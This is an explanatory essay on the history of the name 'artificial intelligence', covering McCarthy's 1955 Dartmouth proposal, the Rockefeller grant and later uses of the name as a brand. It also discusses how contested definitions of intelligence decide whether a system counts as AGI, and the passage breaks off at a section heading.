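# Was "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from the start, and how do definitions of intelligence shape claims about AGI?

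## What it means to call a name marketing and a definition contested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research into getting machines to do things for which people need intelligence. The term is also the everyday name for the systems the field produces. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues gave the field its name in 1955, in a funding request for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The phrase is slightly older. *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Shapiro, 2026) reports its use in a paper-industry trade magazine of January 1947, in an item about a calculating machine called Ace. Two later terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human intellectual ability, and superintelligence, which means AI that greatly exceeds humans in intellectual ability. People who use these terms disagree about where the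 thresholds lie.

Critics who call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term argue that it was a sales label from the start. The definition of intelligence is contested because nobody has settled what intelligence is, so two informed people can look at one system and disagree about whether it is AGI. The two arguments are connected because anyone who calls a machine intelligent makes a promise, and whether that promise has come true depends on what intelligence is. The name now describes working products if intelligence only requires answering hard questions in fluent English, but it may still be an advertisement if a machine must also learn a new trade as quickly as a person does. Settling the argument about the name therefore requires taking some position on the definition.

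### Motive and effect

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that even in the name's initial use "it was a marketing term". In her account, McCarthy and his colleagues wanted a label that would cover a varied set of research problems, please their funder, and set their work apart from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control led by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. She groups all three reasons under marketing, but only pleasing the funder is clearly about money.

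"Marketing" can refer to a motive or an effect. A founder has a marketing motive if he chooses a name mainly to attract money, attention or support. A name has a marketing effect if it attracts those things, whatever the reason for choosing it. Either can occur without the other. A researcher may choose a name out of conviction and find that it attracts funding, or choose one to please a funder who never notices it.

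A case from outside AI shows how little a marketing motive proves about the thing named. Around 1950 the mathematician Richard Bellman, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, wanted a name for his mathematics of decisions made in stages. In the autobiography from which Dreyfus (2002), in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, prints extracts, Bellman recalled that the Secretary of Defense hated the word "research". He therefore chose "dynamic programming" to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics, and he liked "dynamic" partly because nobody could turn it into an insult. Nobody infers from this that dynamic programming doesn't work. (The story is also a warning about founders' memories. Bellman set it in the autumn of 1950, and the secretary in question, Charles Wilson, took office only in 1953.)

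Critics of AI's vocabulary sometimes mix claims about motive with claims about effect. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine terms such as "hallucination" and "reasoning", which have a narrow technical sense and a much richer everyday one. They call this ambiguity strategic because of its foreseeable effect on audiences and the incentives that reward it, whether or not speakers intend to deceive anyone. Researchers could test this claim about marketing effect by studying what audiences believe and what funders pay for. But they also open the paper by stating that McCarthy's label was "intended to attract attention and secure funding". That is a claim about McCarthy's motive in 1955, which evidence about audiences cannot establish.

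A founder might choose a name to raise money, to stand apart from rivals, or to state a goal, and each motive leaves different evidence.

Evidence that the founder chose the name to attract money could include letters or drafts in which he considers how the funder will react to a title, or a plainer title in his private notes than in the application. A memorandum in which the funder admires the name is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would show that the name appealed to the funder, not that the founder chose it for that reason.

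McCarthy's own account supports rivalry as a motive for the name. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field, he wrote that "one of the reasons" for inventing the term was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. This is good evidence, but he wrote it decades after inventing the term, and "one of the reasons" leaves room for others.

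Applicants for funding describe their goals in order to persuade, so their descriptions alone are weak evidence of what they intended. The evidence would be stronger if the work they planned matched the name, and if they kept using the name when no funding was at stake or after it had become embarrassing.

In the same review, McCarthy criticized one of the book's contributors for speculating about the founders' aims without interviewing them or looking for documents. He wrote that anyone who wanted to know what the founders had in mind should get the proposal, and that anyone who wanted to know why the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500 could ask whether someone there had written a memorandum at the time.

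The motives can mix, and the word "brand" describes the result without assuming how much each contributed. The historian Thomas Haigh calls AI a brand in the talk *Artificial Intelligence*. He doesn't mean it as an insult, because he thinks all disciplines are brands in a sense, though AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers. In Haigh's sense, a brand unites things that are otherwise distinct, marks ownership, and outlives particular products. It can also be aspirational, as AI is in naming itself after its objective. Haigh calls that objective unobtainable, which is already a claim about what intelligence is.

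### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion over AGI comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, could attempt almost any task that could be put into words, but did most of them badly. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, uses these examples to explain why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, can argue that AGI arrived when machines "started to have language". His argument is plausible if "general" means broad.

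Musser describes how the idea of generality has merged with that of superhuman ability, so many people who say "AGI" now mean something closer to superintelligence. He writes that AI systems met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lack essential faculties required by others. Bender finds a similar ambiguity in "AI" itself, which could require a system to do *something* that only people could do before or *anything* people can do.

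### Tests that settle a word, and words that stay in dispute

One way to settle a dispute over a definition is to make the definition operational, which means naming the test or measurement that decides whether the term applies. If "fever" means a body temperature above 38 degrees, for example, people can check for it with a thermometer. The idea goes back to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) calls this formula drastic, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner objected in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* that nobody can take it literally. If the test is the whole meaning, then two people with different tests for intelligence have different concepts and do not actually disagree, even though both feel that they do.

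The usual, milder practice is to choose a test as a workable stand-in for intelligence and admit that it is one. The choice of test still reflects values. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, aimed for a clear operational definition and excluded physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call that exclusion unexplained, since physical tasks are no harder to test than others. By contrast, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a physical test in which the machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace such differences to "intelligence" being what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent classifies it and also praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves praise.

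In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) described how people dispute words of this kind. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera still agree about what "oils" means. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may also disagree about how the term should be used. Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points, judges or end of season, and in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others might favour swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, knowing that the others don't accept it. Gallie thought such disputes could be "perfectly genuine", sustained by respectable arguments and evidence even though no argument resolves them.

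Gallie set several conditions for calling a concept contested in his sense. People must use the word to praise an achievement; the achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders; it must be open to change that nobody can predict; and each party must use the word knowing that others contest that use. Gallie added two requirements to distinguish these concepts from merely confused ones, which can look much the same from outside. All the parties must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

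*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that "intelligence" has several of the properties of an essentially contested concept, but leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human mind, though some formal definitions of intelligence don't refer to humans at all. If there is no common exemplar, the camps are arguing about different concepts, and the sensible remedy would be separate words: one for a system that can do most paid work, say, and another for a system that learns new skills as fast as a person. That would end much of the disagreement over AGI, but the camps would still compete for the term itself. According to Aguilera Briones, whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and with that, company valuations and the timing of regulation.

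### Four choices that change the verdict

A definition of AGI can look like a plain description and still contain choices that determine in advance whether a system qualifies. The four that matter most are how well the system must perform, which group it is compared with, how its separate abilities are combined into one verdict, and what outside help it may use.

A hypothetical AI system takes five tests, each marked out of 100. It scores 95 in mathematics, 95 in factual knowledge, 85 in writing, 60 in planning and 15 in remembering things over several weeks, an average of 70. In this example, ordinary adults score 50 on each test and professionals in the relevant field score 80. Engineers can also attach a notebook program that stores and retrieves the system's notes, which raises its memory score to 55. Researchers use the term "harness" for the software around a model during a test, including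 its memory, tools and settings.

| Threshold | Comparison group | How abilities combine | Outside help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the group | Ordinary adults | Average | None | Passes (70 against 50) |
| Beat the group by half | Ordinary adults | Average | None | Fails (70 against 75) |
| Match the group | Professionals | Average | None | Fails (70 against 80) |
| Match the group | Ordinary adults | Every ability must reach the mark | None | Fails (lowest score 15) |
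| Match the group | Ordinary adults | Every ability must reach the mark | Notebook program | Passes (lowest score 55) |

Every row of the table describes the same model and assumes the same list of abilities. If that list included Wozniak's coffee-making test, a system without a body would fail under any rule that requires every ability.

Real definitions contain the same unstated decisions. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" requires systems to do better than humans but doesn't specify by how much. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. "Most" lets a system fail at a minority of the work, and "highly autonomous" limits human help without specifying which tools the system may use. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that this wording, unlike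 many other definitions, does not explicitly stress generality, the G in AGI.

Aguilera Briones tested a real claim against the competing definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it passed only under definitions based on task performance. It did not pass under those based on learning efficiency or a balanced profile of human mental abilities, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so this is more a worked example than a measurement. Aguilera Briones also argues that a definition from someone who profits by a particular verdict "is not thereby false", though it is less fit to serve as a public standard. Bellman's choice of a name should be judged the same way.

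### Vague terms and empty claims

People can say true things about AI and AGI before the definitions are settled, because a vague word can still have cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the standard example: no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but Picasso was clearly bald. Similarly, "A pocket calculator is not AGI" is true on any definition in serious use. Gallie held the same view of democracy, a concept he found extremely vague, "but not, I think, hopelessly so". Bender therefore goes too far when, in an interview with Gulan (2026), she calls statements by people who have not defined "AI" "empty and meaningless".

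Bender's encyclopedia article makes a milder claim, that discussions without working definitions "risk incoherence", which is much easier to accept. The risk is greatest in borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness divides into two sorts. In the first, the question is clear but we lack the means to answer it. For example, nobody may have tested yet whether a system can remember a conversation for a month, and more testing will help. In the second, the question itself is incomplete because the speaker's habits of language never fixed an answer. This is the case when someone announces that a system with the scores in the table "is AGI" without naming a threshold, a comparison group or a rule about notebooks. The speaker might complete the question by saying what would count as failure, but running the five tests again will not complete it.

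## The 1955 grant proposal that named the field

Whether "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start depends on what John McCarthy had in mind during a few months of 1955. His motive is easier to check than most because the Rockefeller Foundation kept its file on the grant, people who came to Dartmouth kept letters and notes, and McCarthy explained the name at least three times afterwards.

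Bender, who makes the strongest version of the charge, calls the name a "wrapper" for the founders' varied research problems. She also objects that McCarthy and his co-authors called their central assumption a "conjecture", which in her view spared them from supporting it or defining its terms.

The journalist Karen Hao gives another version in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). As Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, relays it, McCarthy issued a call for papers on "automata studies", found the results disappointing, and renamed the topic of his conference "artificial intelligence". Hao cites a historian who regards this renaming as the field's original sin. (Newfield would rather blame Alan Turing, who had already encouraged people to see computing as a semblance of human intelligence.)

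Thomas Haigh makes a milder claim in *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, where he writes that AI "began as a brand". Researchers at a few elite institutions used it to tie their work to lofty goals, win research support and strengthen their position within computer science, which was just forming. Haigh is describing how people used the name once they had it, so he could be right even if McCarthy chose it for another reason.

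### Giant brains

Computers were described in glamorous terms before McCarthy named the field, so his name was not what first made them seem more than plain calculating machines. When the mathematician John von Neumann described the architecture of the modern computer in 1945, he called its logic elements neurons, its components organs and its store a memory, a term that no longer seems odd. Four years later Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, the first popular book about computers. He expected the machines to match the human brain quickly and then surpass it, and he forecast machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychotherapy.

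Berkeley could be so confident partly because his definition was so easy to meet. He called a machine a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another, and had flexible control over the order of its operations. His readers could build one at home by following his instructions for Simon, a device made of two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of homemade paper-tape readers.

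The Rockefeller Foundation had encountered this kind of language even earlier. In the 1930s it funded a huge analog computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Rockefeller Archive Center's papers on that grant include a December 1937 piece entitled "A Roomful of Brains".

Haigh argues that the founders of AI were claiming less than Berkeley had. They counted only certain difficult activities as thought, such as learning, forming concepts and using language, which Haigh calls "a retreat from the radical idea that every digital computer was already thinking". By their standard, a payroll program did not think. The retreat is easier to see in hindsight than in the proposal itself, which Haigh's talk describes as ambivalent about whether existing computers were thinking. Still, anyone who wanted to sell a computer project in 1955 by comparing computers to brains could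 have chosen from plenty of stronger phrases than "artificial intelligence".

There were also several more sober names. Cybernetics was the best known, and its proponents had adopted that name after first trying to found a "Teleological Society". Some people worked on automata theory. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were writing a program to prove theorems in logic, called their subject "complex information processing". In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) uses unpublished archives to trace the relationships between these groups, which he describes as complex. Individual researchers did not use the terms consistently either. Ray Solomonoff, who spent the whole summer of 1956 at Dartmouth, had told a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics was his chief interest, but in his Dartmouth notes he mostly wrote "T.M.", for thinking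 machine.

Researchers who gave their work duller names could be just as boastful. Simon, who called his work "complex information processing," told his students in early 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Two years later the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented his Perceptron, a simple pattern-recognizing system, as something like a human brain, and the *New York Times* announced that the machine would one day be conscious of its own existence.

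### The book with the modest title

McCarthy had already tried working under a modest name. In the summer of 1952 he was at Bell Laboratories in the group of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the two decided to collect a volume of papers related to machine intelligence. McCarthy's memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) records that Shannon wanted a modest title so as not to seem arrogant, and that "any phrase suggesting machine intelligence was out". They called the volume *Automata Studies*, and it came out in 1956.

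McCarthy thought many of the papers that arrived were pedestrian. He was more generous about them in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), an interview with his Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson. He had wanted papers on artificial intelligence and got one or two, he said, but several contributors wrote "just about automatons". One of those papers, by the logician Stephen Kleene, became the most famous early work on automata, so McCarthy conceded he had no right to complain.

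Hao's story, at least as Newfield relays it, confuses two separate projects, the book *Automata Studies* and the Dartmouth summer. The book's editors solicited the papers by mail, and it kept its title. Many people have confused the two. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, describes a 1952 conference on automata studies, but McCarthy says in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that no such conference took place.

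Calling the term a marketing trick would roughly fit if McCarthy had renamed an existing project, improving the label while the work stayed the same. But he complained that a modest label had attracted the wrong work. Shannon's title indicated that the editors wanted papers about automata, and many contributors submitted them. Hao is still right that the disappointment with the papers came before the bolder name.

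### From first approach to proposal

McCarthy arrived at Dartmouth as a mathematician in February 1955, and that month he asked the Rockefeller Foundation about funding for a summer seminar of around ten people. The dates come from Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on a copy of the foundation's file. According to the National Research Council, he first contacted Warren Weaver, the foundation's director for the natural sciences and Shannon's co-author on a book about information theory. Weaver and his colleague Robert Morison, the director for biological and medical research, were both sceptical.

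In June, McCarthy and Shannon met Morison to discuss what sort of proposal might succeed. Morison doubted that the foundation would fund anything so visionary, but advised them, among other things, to widen the range of participants. The two then brought in Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets, and Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of IBM's 701 computer. All four put their names to a proposal dated 31 August 1955 and sent it to Morison on 2 September.

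It is unclear exactly when McCarthy settled on the name. If he was already using it in February, he chose it before anyone at the foundation had told him what they liked. If he first used it after the June meeting, a critic could argue that he chose it to please the foundation. The Rockefeller Archive Center puts the first known use of the term in the proposal itself. The 1947 trade magazine is older, but McCarthy is unlikely to have read it. Grace Solomonoff says he picked the name "early in 1955", before he approached the foundation, but she cites a history published in 2010 rather than a letter from the file. The earliest firm date is therefore the end of August, after Morison's advice, so the critic's version remains possible.

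The way the four men used the phrase is slight evidence against the idea that it began as a marketing term. In Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, the linguist Mark Liberman points out that it appears repeatedly in the proposal without quotation marks, capitals or any other sign that it is new. He infers that people were already using it in conversation, or that the authors thought its meaning was obvious. A reader of the post quoted a 1951 science-fiction magazine that described a robot with "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". McCarthy himself vaguely felt he had come across the phrase before, but in fifty years he never traced it. People don't usually introduce a slogan this way, although they can choose an existing phrase for its appeal.

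### What the proposal promised

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for a "2 month, 10 man study". They based it on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of these goals in a single summer.

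They listed seven topics:

- automatic computers and the programs for them
- how to program a computer to use a language
- neuron nets
- how to measure the complexity of a calculation
- self-improvement
- abstraction
- randomness and creativity

Each author then added his own plan. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computing machines, and Rochester wanted to use randomness to get originality from a program.

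I think Bender's complaint about the conjecture is half right, because the whole project depends on the conjecture and the proposal does not argue for it. But mathematicians use "conjecture" for a statement that nobody has proved yet, so the applicants were admitting that they had no proof. People trying to sell an idea tend to make firmer claims. The proposal also gave a definition of sorts. Grace Solomonoff quotes a sentence, missing from Ray's copy, that defines the artificial intelligence problem as that of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This is the kind of working definition that Bender says discussions of AI need. But it is weak, because it depends on what people call intelligent in a person, and they may change their minds about that once a machine can do it.

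Her word "wrapper" fits Shannon's plan better than it fits the other topics, since his plan could have gone to a funder under almost any title. Language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity all belong under a title about intelligence, and a plainer phrase that covers all four would be hard to find.

The promise about the summer looks more like salesmanship than the name does, but McCarthy seems to have believed it. He had heard of a summer study on a defense topic that people judged a success, and he reasoned that enough clever people working full time could do the same for machine intelligence. In 2007 he called the idea "very much over optimistic". Only he, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the full eight weeks. Others came for a few days or weeks, mostly to describe their existing work. The group had no joint project. When McCarthy asked them in August about working together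 on chess, Minsky was very much against it and Rochester said he would go along if there was nothing better.

### A modest gamble

The four had asked for $13,500 for two months. Weaver left the decision to Morison, who wrote to McCarthy on 30 November 1955 and offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison explained that people at the foundation generally felt "this new field of mathematical models for thought" was very challenging in the long run but still difficult to grasp clearly. That justified "a modest gamble" on a new approach, he wrote, but his colleagues hesitated to risk any substantial amount.

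By then Morison had had a proposal with "artificial intelligence" in its title for nearly three months, but he described the field with a phrase of his own. His phrase is duller and arguably more accurate. His reason for caution also somewhat weakens the theory that the name sold the proposal, since the foundation was troubled that it couldn't see clearly what the field was.

In its history, the National Research Council instead credits Shannon for the foundation's decision to pay anything at all, concluding that McCarthy would not have received the attention he did without him. Shannon was famous and had written a book with Weaver, whereas McCarthy was an assistant professor in his first year at Dartmouth. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation also helped by supporting their own researchers' attendance, so the grant mainly had to cover the academics.

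### McCarthy's explanations

The earliest explanation of the name attributed to McCarthy comes from a televised debate in June 1973 about the Lighthill report, a critical survey of AI research. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* lists him as a speaker alongside Lighthill and two other scientists. Some accounts have him telling the audience that he invented the term while he and his colleagues were trying to get money for a summer study. If he did, that is the closest he ever came to confirming the charge that the term was marketing. Even then, he may have needed a title for the grant application without choosing its words to please the funder.

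In the 1987 memoir he connected the name to *Automata Studies*. He had tried hiding the goal in that volume, and he found the papers he received pedestrian. Afterwards, he wrote, "I wanted to nail the flag to the mast", meaning that he wanted to commit to the goal publicly.

His review of the book of essays on AI must date from about the same time or a little later, since it mentions a 1987 conference. In it he wrote that he chose the name partly to escape cybernetics and Norbert Wiener. He was answering a contributor whose guesses about who influenced whom he considered wrong, so he naturally discussed influences and rivals. He gave his plainest account to Nilsson in 2007: "I had to call it something, so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence'."

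These explanations are compatible, since McCarthy could have needed a title, wanted a bold one, and wanted to avoid "cybernetics". Grace Solomonoff adds that he chose the name partly for its neutrality. That fits with wanting a bold title because the name is neutral about methods, not about the goal. People who use it commit to a goal but can pursue it with logic, neuron nets or anything else, whereas "automata" and "cybernetics" were both tied to particular methods.

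McCarthy's recollections may not be reliable, because his memory was ordinary. He remembered asking the foundation for $15,000, but the figure in the archive is $13,500. He also misdated the BBC debate to 1974. In his memoir he doubted that they had spent all of the $7,500 grant, yet in an interview toward the end of his life he complained that Rockefeller had not given them "anywhere near enough money". Both could be true if the small grant discouraged people from coming. He had also believed that the 1948 symposium that first gave him the idea of intelligent machines had discussed artificial intelligence, but when he looked up the proceedings decades later, he found no hint of it.

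He warned readers of the memoir that he had not interviewed anyone or looked at documents, and that "a historian is required for that".

### Why he chose it

One reason to think McCarthy chose the name to get money is that its first known use by anyone in the field is in a funding application. Bender cites only that proposal, and no letter or draft in which anyone considers how the foundation would react to the title. Her view also gets some support from a report she doesn't mention, which McCarthy circulated privately in December 1956, after the grant was over. Grace Solomonoff's bibliography lists it as "Dartmouth mathematics project". If McCarthy had made his work sound more impressive for a funder, we would expect him to use a plainer title in private. But this is a single title, written more than a year after the proposal, and he may have chosen it because he worked in a mathematics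 department.

Several things suggest that McCarthy didn't choose the name as marketing. Shannon, the most eminent person he worked with, had told him that a phrase about machine intelligence would look arrogant. Shannon may have been wrong, or may have changed his mind by 1955, when he signed the proposal. But McCarthy had good reason to think the name might put serious people off.

The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for Wiener's work with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in the 1940s, which led to cybernetics. An applicant who cared mainly about pleasing the foundation might well have presented his project as the next step in cybernetics, but McCarthy chose a name that distanced his project from it. The foundation may have lost interest in cybernetics by 1955, which would have made that distance an advantage, but someone would need to show that from the file.

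The group also used the term when no money was at stake, which suggests that they meant it. In July 1956 Minsky circulated a private paper called "A Framework for an Artificial Intelligence". Ray Solomonoff, who preferred "T.M.", wrote in his notes that Shannon was not too enthused about the relevance of chess to "the art. int. problem". When McCarthy sent Morison the list of participants in May 1956, he described the summer's work as finding a way to program a calculator to form concepts and generalizations. People selling a project to a foundation don't usually describe it so modestly, though McCarthy already had the grant by then.

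There is better evidence for rivalry with cybernetics, since McCarthy admitted it. It was partly a scientific disagreement about analog feedback, since by 1956 he and Minsky were expressing their ideas as proposals for computer programs. It was also partly personal, as his remark about having to accept Wiener as a guru shows. But the break with cybernetics was far from complete. Neuron nets were on the list of topics. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a leading British cybernetician, led a session at Dartmouth on 23 July and mentioned his new book, *Introduction to Cybernetics*. Warren McCulloch, whose model of the neuron had inspired von Neumann's vocabulary, also came. Wiener himself is thirtieth on a list by another participant, Trenchard More, of people who attended, took an interest or seemed worth inviting. McCarthy was happy to have cyberneticians at the workshop but didn't want to work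 under their name.

Bender counts this distancing as marketing, and businesses do try to set their products apart from competitors' products. But by that standard, nearly every new discipline has a marketing term for a name, including cybernetics. Haigh can accept this because his notion of a brand is broad. Bender's argument depends on "marketing" being a criticism, and the criticism weakens as the word applies to more disciplines.

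Of the possible motives, the wish to state a goal has the most evidence behind it. McCarthy traced his interest in intelligent machines to 1948, years before he needed a grant for them, and he had seen what happened to a project that concealed its aim. The topics in the proposal also mostly match the title. He was still defending the ambition half a century later. When Nilsson spoke of computers imitating intelligence, McCarthy interrupted to object to the word, because he wanted computers to *be* intelligent.

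The charge that McCarthy chose the name mainly to get money from the Rockefeller Foundation is unproven and, on the present record, probably false. But he did want the name to attract the right people, and that was a marketing motive if the term covers seeking attention for a goal you sincerely hold. He had other motives too, and his own explanations don't show how much this one mattered. A letter from the spring of 1955 could still change this conclusion. If McCarthy called the project something else in February and "artificial intelligence" only after Morison's advice in June, the money motive would deserve much more weight than I have given it.

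### What the name brought in

A name can attract funding even if nobody chose it for that purpose, so whether this one did is a separate question. There is little sign that it helped at the Rockefeller Foundation. The applicants received slightly more than half of what they requested, from a director who described the field in other words. We can't know whether the application would have done better or worse under a title such as "Automata Studies II". Morison was pleased enough in November 1956, when McCarthy sent him a paper by Ray Solomonoff that had come out of the summer project, but the foundation's spending on computer science peaked with Dartmouth.

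McCarthy believed that the effect came later. In the memoir he credits the Dartmouth project with having "named the subject". He gives the example of Jerome Wiesner, the head of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, who received him and Minsky "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare" when they told him in the spring of 1958 that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory.

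McCarthy told the story differently in 2007. He and Minsky had just decided they wanted an AI project when Wiesner came down the hall and asked what they needed. McCarthy said a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. "And how about six graduate students?" said Wiesner, who had committed himself to supporting six mathematics students on a large military contract and had no idea what to do with them. In this version, that commitment is enough to explain Wiesner's enthusiasm. The name may have helped by sparing McCarthy a long explanation, but two young mathematicians with almost any respectable project might have got the same six students.

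Newell and Simon kept the label "complex information processing" for some years after Dartmouth, and the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded their work throughout. McCarthy considered them the people furthest ahead in 1956. This is hard to reconcile with another remark in his memoir, that the organizations that resisted the name longest "didn't contribute much to the subject". Newell and Simon are an imperfect comparison, because Simon already had a reputation and a consultancy at RAND, but their case shows that researchers could do the same kind of work in the same years, with military funding, without calling it AI.

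The name did not protect anyone at IBM either. The company had employed McCarthy for a summer and tolerated early work on checkers, but it then became less supportive. An internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, and McCarthy thought Rochester had probably harmed his own career there by being enthusiastic about AI.

The large sums came in the 1960s from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. One ARPA-funded project at MIT spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant every year. McCarthy credited luck and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office. The agency had new money when McCarthy and his colleagues were ready to ask for some, and Licklider thought the military's command and control systems needed basic research to support them.

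Here, though, the name may have been useful. Licklider treated AI as a broad category that included theorem proving, language processing, pattern recognition, graphics and robots, and he and his successors supported work on all of them. The National Research Council found the categories so broad that for ten or fifteen years McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their institutions' research as essentially free of any immediate application. The name suited that arrangement because it committed them to a distant goal but to no particular method. Bender objects to the same breadth in the proposal, and in 1955 it left Morison unsure what he was funding. Licklider, who had far more to spend, seems not to have minded it.

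## How researchers dropped, replaced and readopted the name

The history of the name after 1956 is a good test of Thomas Haigh's claim that AI is a brand. If researchers used the name mainly to win money and prestige, they should have adopted it when funders liked it and dropped it when funders didn't. Groups doing the same work should also have called it different things, depending on whom they needed to impress. If the name was mainly a description, researchers should have kept using it for the same techniques, or at least the same goal, whether or not funders liked it.

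### Reluctant adopters

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell kept calling their subject "complex information processing" for years after Dartmouth. Simon explained why in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), in a chapter that began as a lecture at MIT in 1968. His dictionary gave "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" as synonyms for "artificial", so he asked his audience to take the word to mean only "man-made". In a footnote, he said he was not responsible for the phrase "artificial intelligence". He thought someone had coined it at MIT, although he had been at Dartmouth in 1956.

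Simon's group also liked "simulation of cognitive processes", but according to the dictionary "to simulate" can mean to have the appearance of a thing without the reality. Simon wrote that "artificial intelligence" seemed to be "here to stay", and that it might prove "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, had a similar complaint. Pamela McCorduck quotes him in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, as saying that "artificial" made the work sound phony.

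In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy gives a more flattering reason for the name's success, writing that people came to accept the importance of stating the field's long-term goal in its name. Neither he nor Simon mentions money. Newell and Simon already had plenty of funding under their duller name and seem to have given in to common usage, which fits neither the marketing explanation nor McCarthy's especially well.

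### What makes the name a brand

Haigh thinks the brand, rather than a shared technique, held together the many different things people have called AI. The summary of his talk *The Brand That Wouldn't Die* describes "a rotating cast of technologies" that had little to do with one another or with how people think.

For decades, a small group decided what belonged under the AI brand. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), one of his columns for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, written by eight people who all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. At the field's international conference in 1977, Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students gave six of the nine invited papers.

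Brands also help people sell things. Haigh's talk lists what people have sold under the "artificial intelligence" brand: research projects to funding agencies, degree programs to students and, in boom years, startups to investors and funding initiatives to governments. Buyers often judge a product by its brand instead of examining it, so a small program with limited goals looks more important if it counts as a step toward a thinking machine.

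Haigh claims that whether work was called AI had more to do with people, institutions and funding than with its technical content. His columns, including *Conjoined Twins* and *Between the Booms* (2024), give several examples.

| Task | Under the AI label | Under another label |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best route | A*, published in 1968 by the team behind the robot Shakey | Edsger Dijkstra's earlier, closely related algorithm |
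| Applying rules written by hand | Expert systems in the 1980s | "Business logic" in the 1990s |
| Training simulated neurons | "Neuron nets" in the 1955 proposal, and most AI today | Pattern recognition, machine learning and deep learning in between |
| Recognizing speech | ARPA's program of the 1970s | IBM's project of the same decade |
| Proving theorems | Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist | Later and far more capable provers |

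Route-finding, rules and neural networks are good evidence for Haigh, because the methods under the two labels were the same or nearly so. Speech and theorem-proving are weaker evidence. IBM's group, led by Fred Jelinek, gave up on encoding linguistic knowledge and trained a statistical model on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust cases. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The later theorem provers also made no claim to work as human minds do. In these two cases the label may have told people something real, namely whether the builders thought they were reproducing human reasoning. (IBM also had a commercial reason to avoid the label, if McCarthy is right that the company was intolerant of AI from 1959 until about 1983.)

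### A winter in which membership tripled

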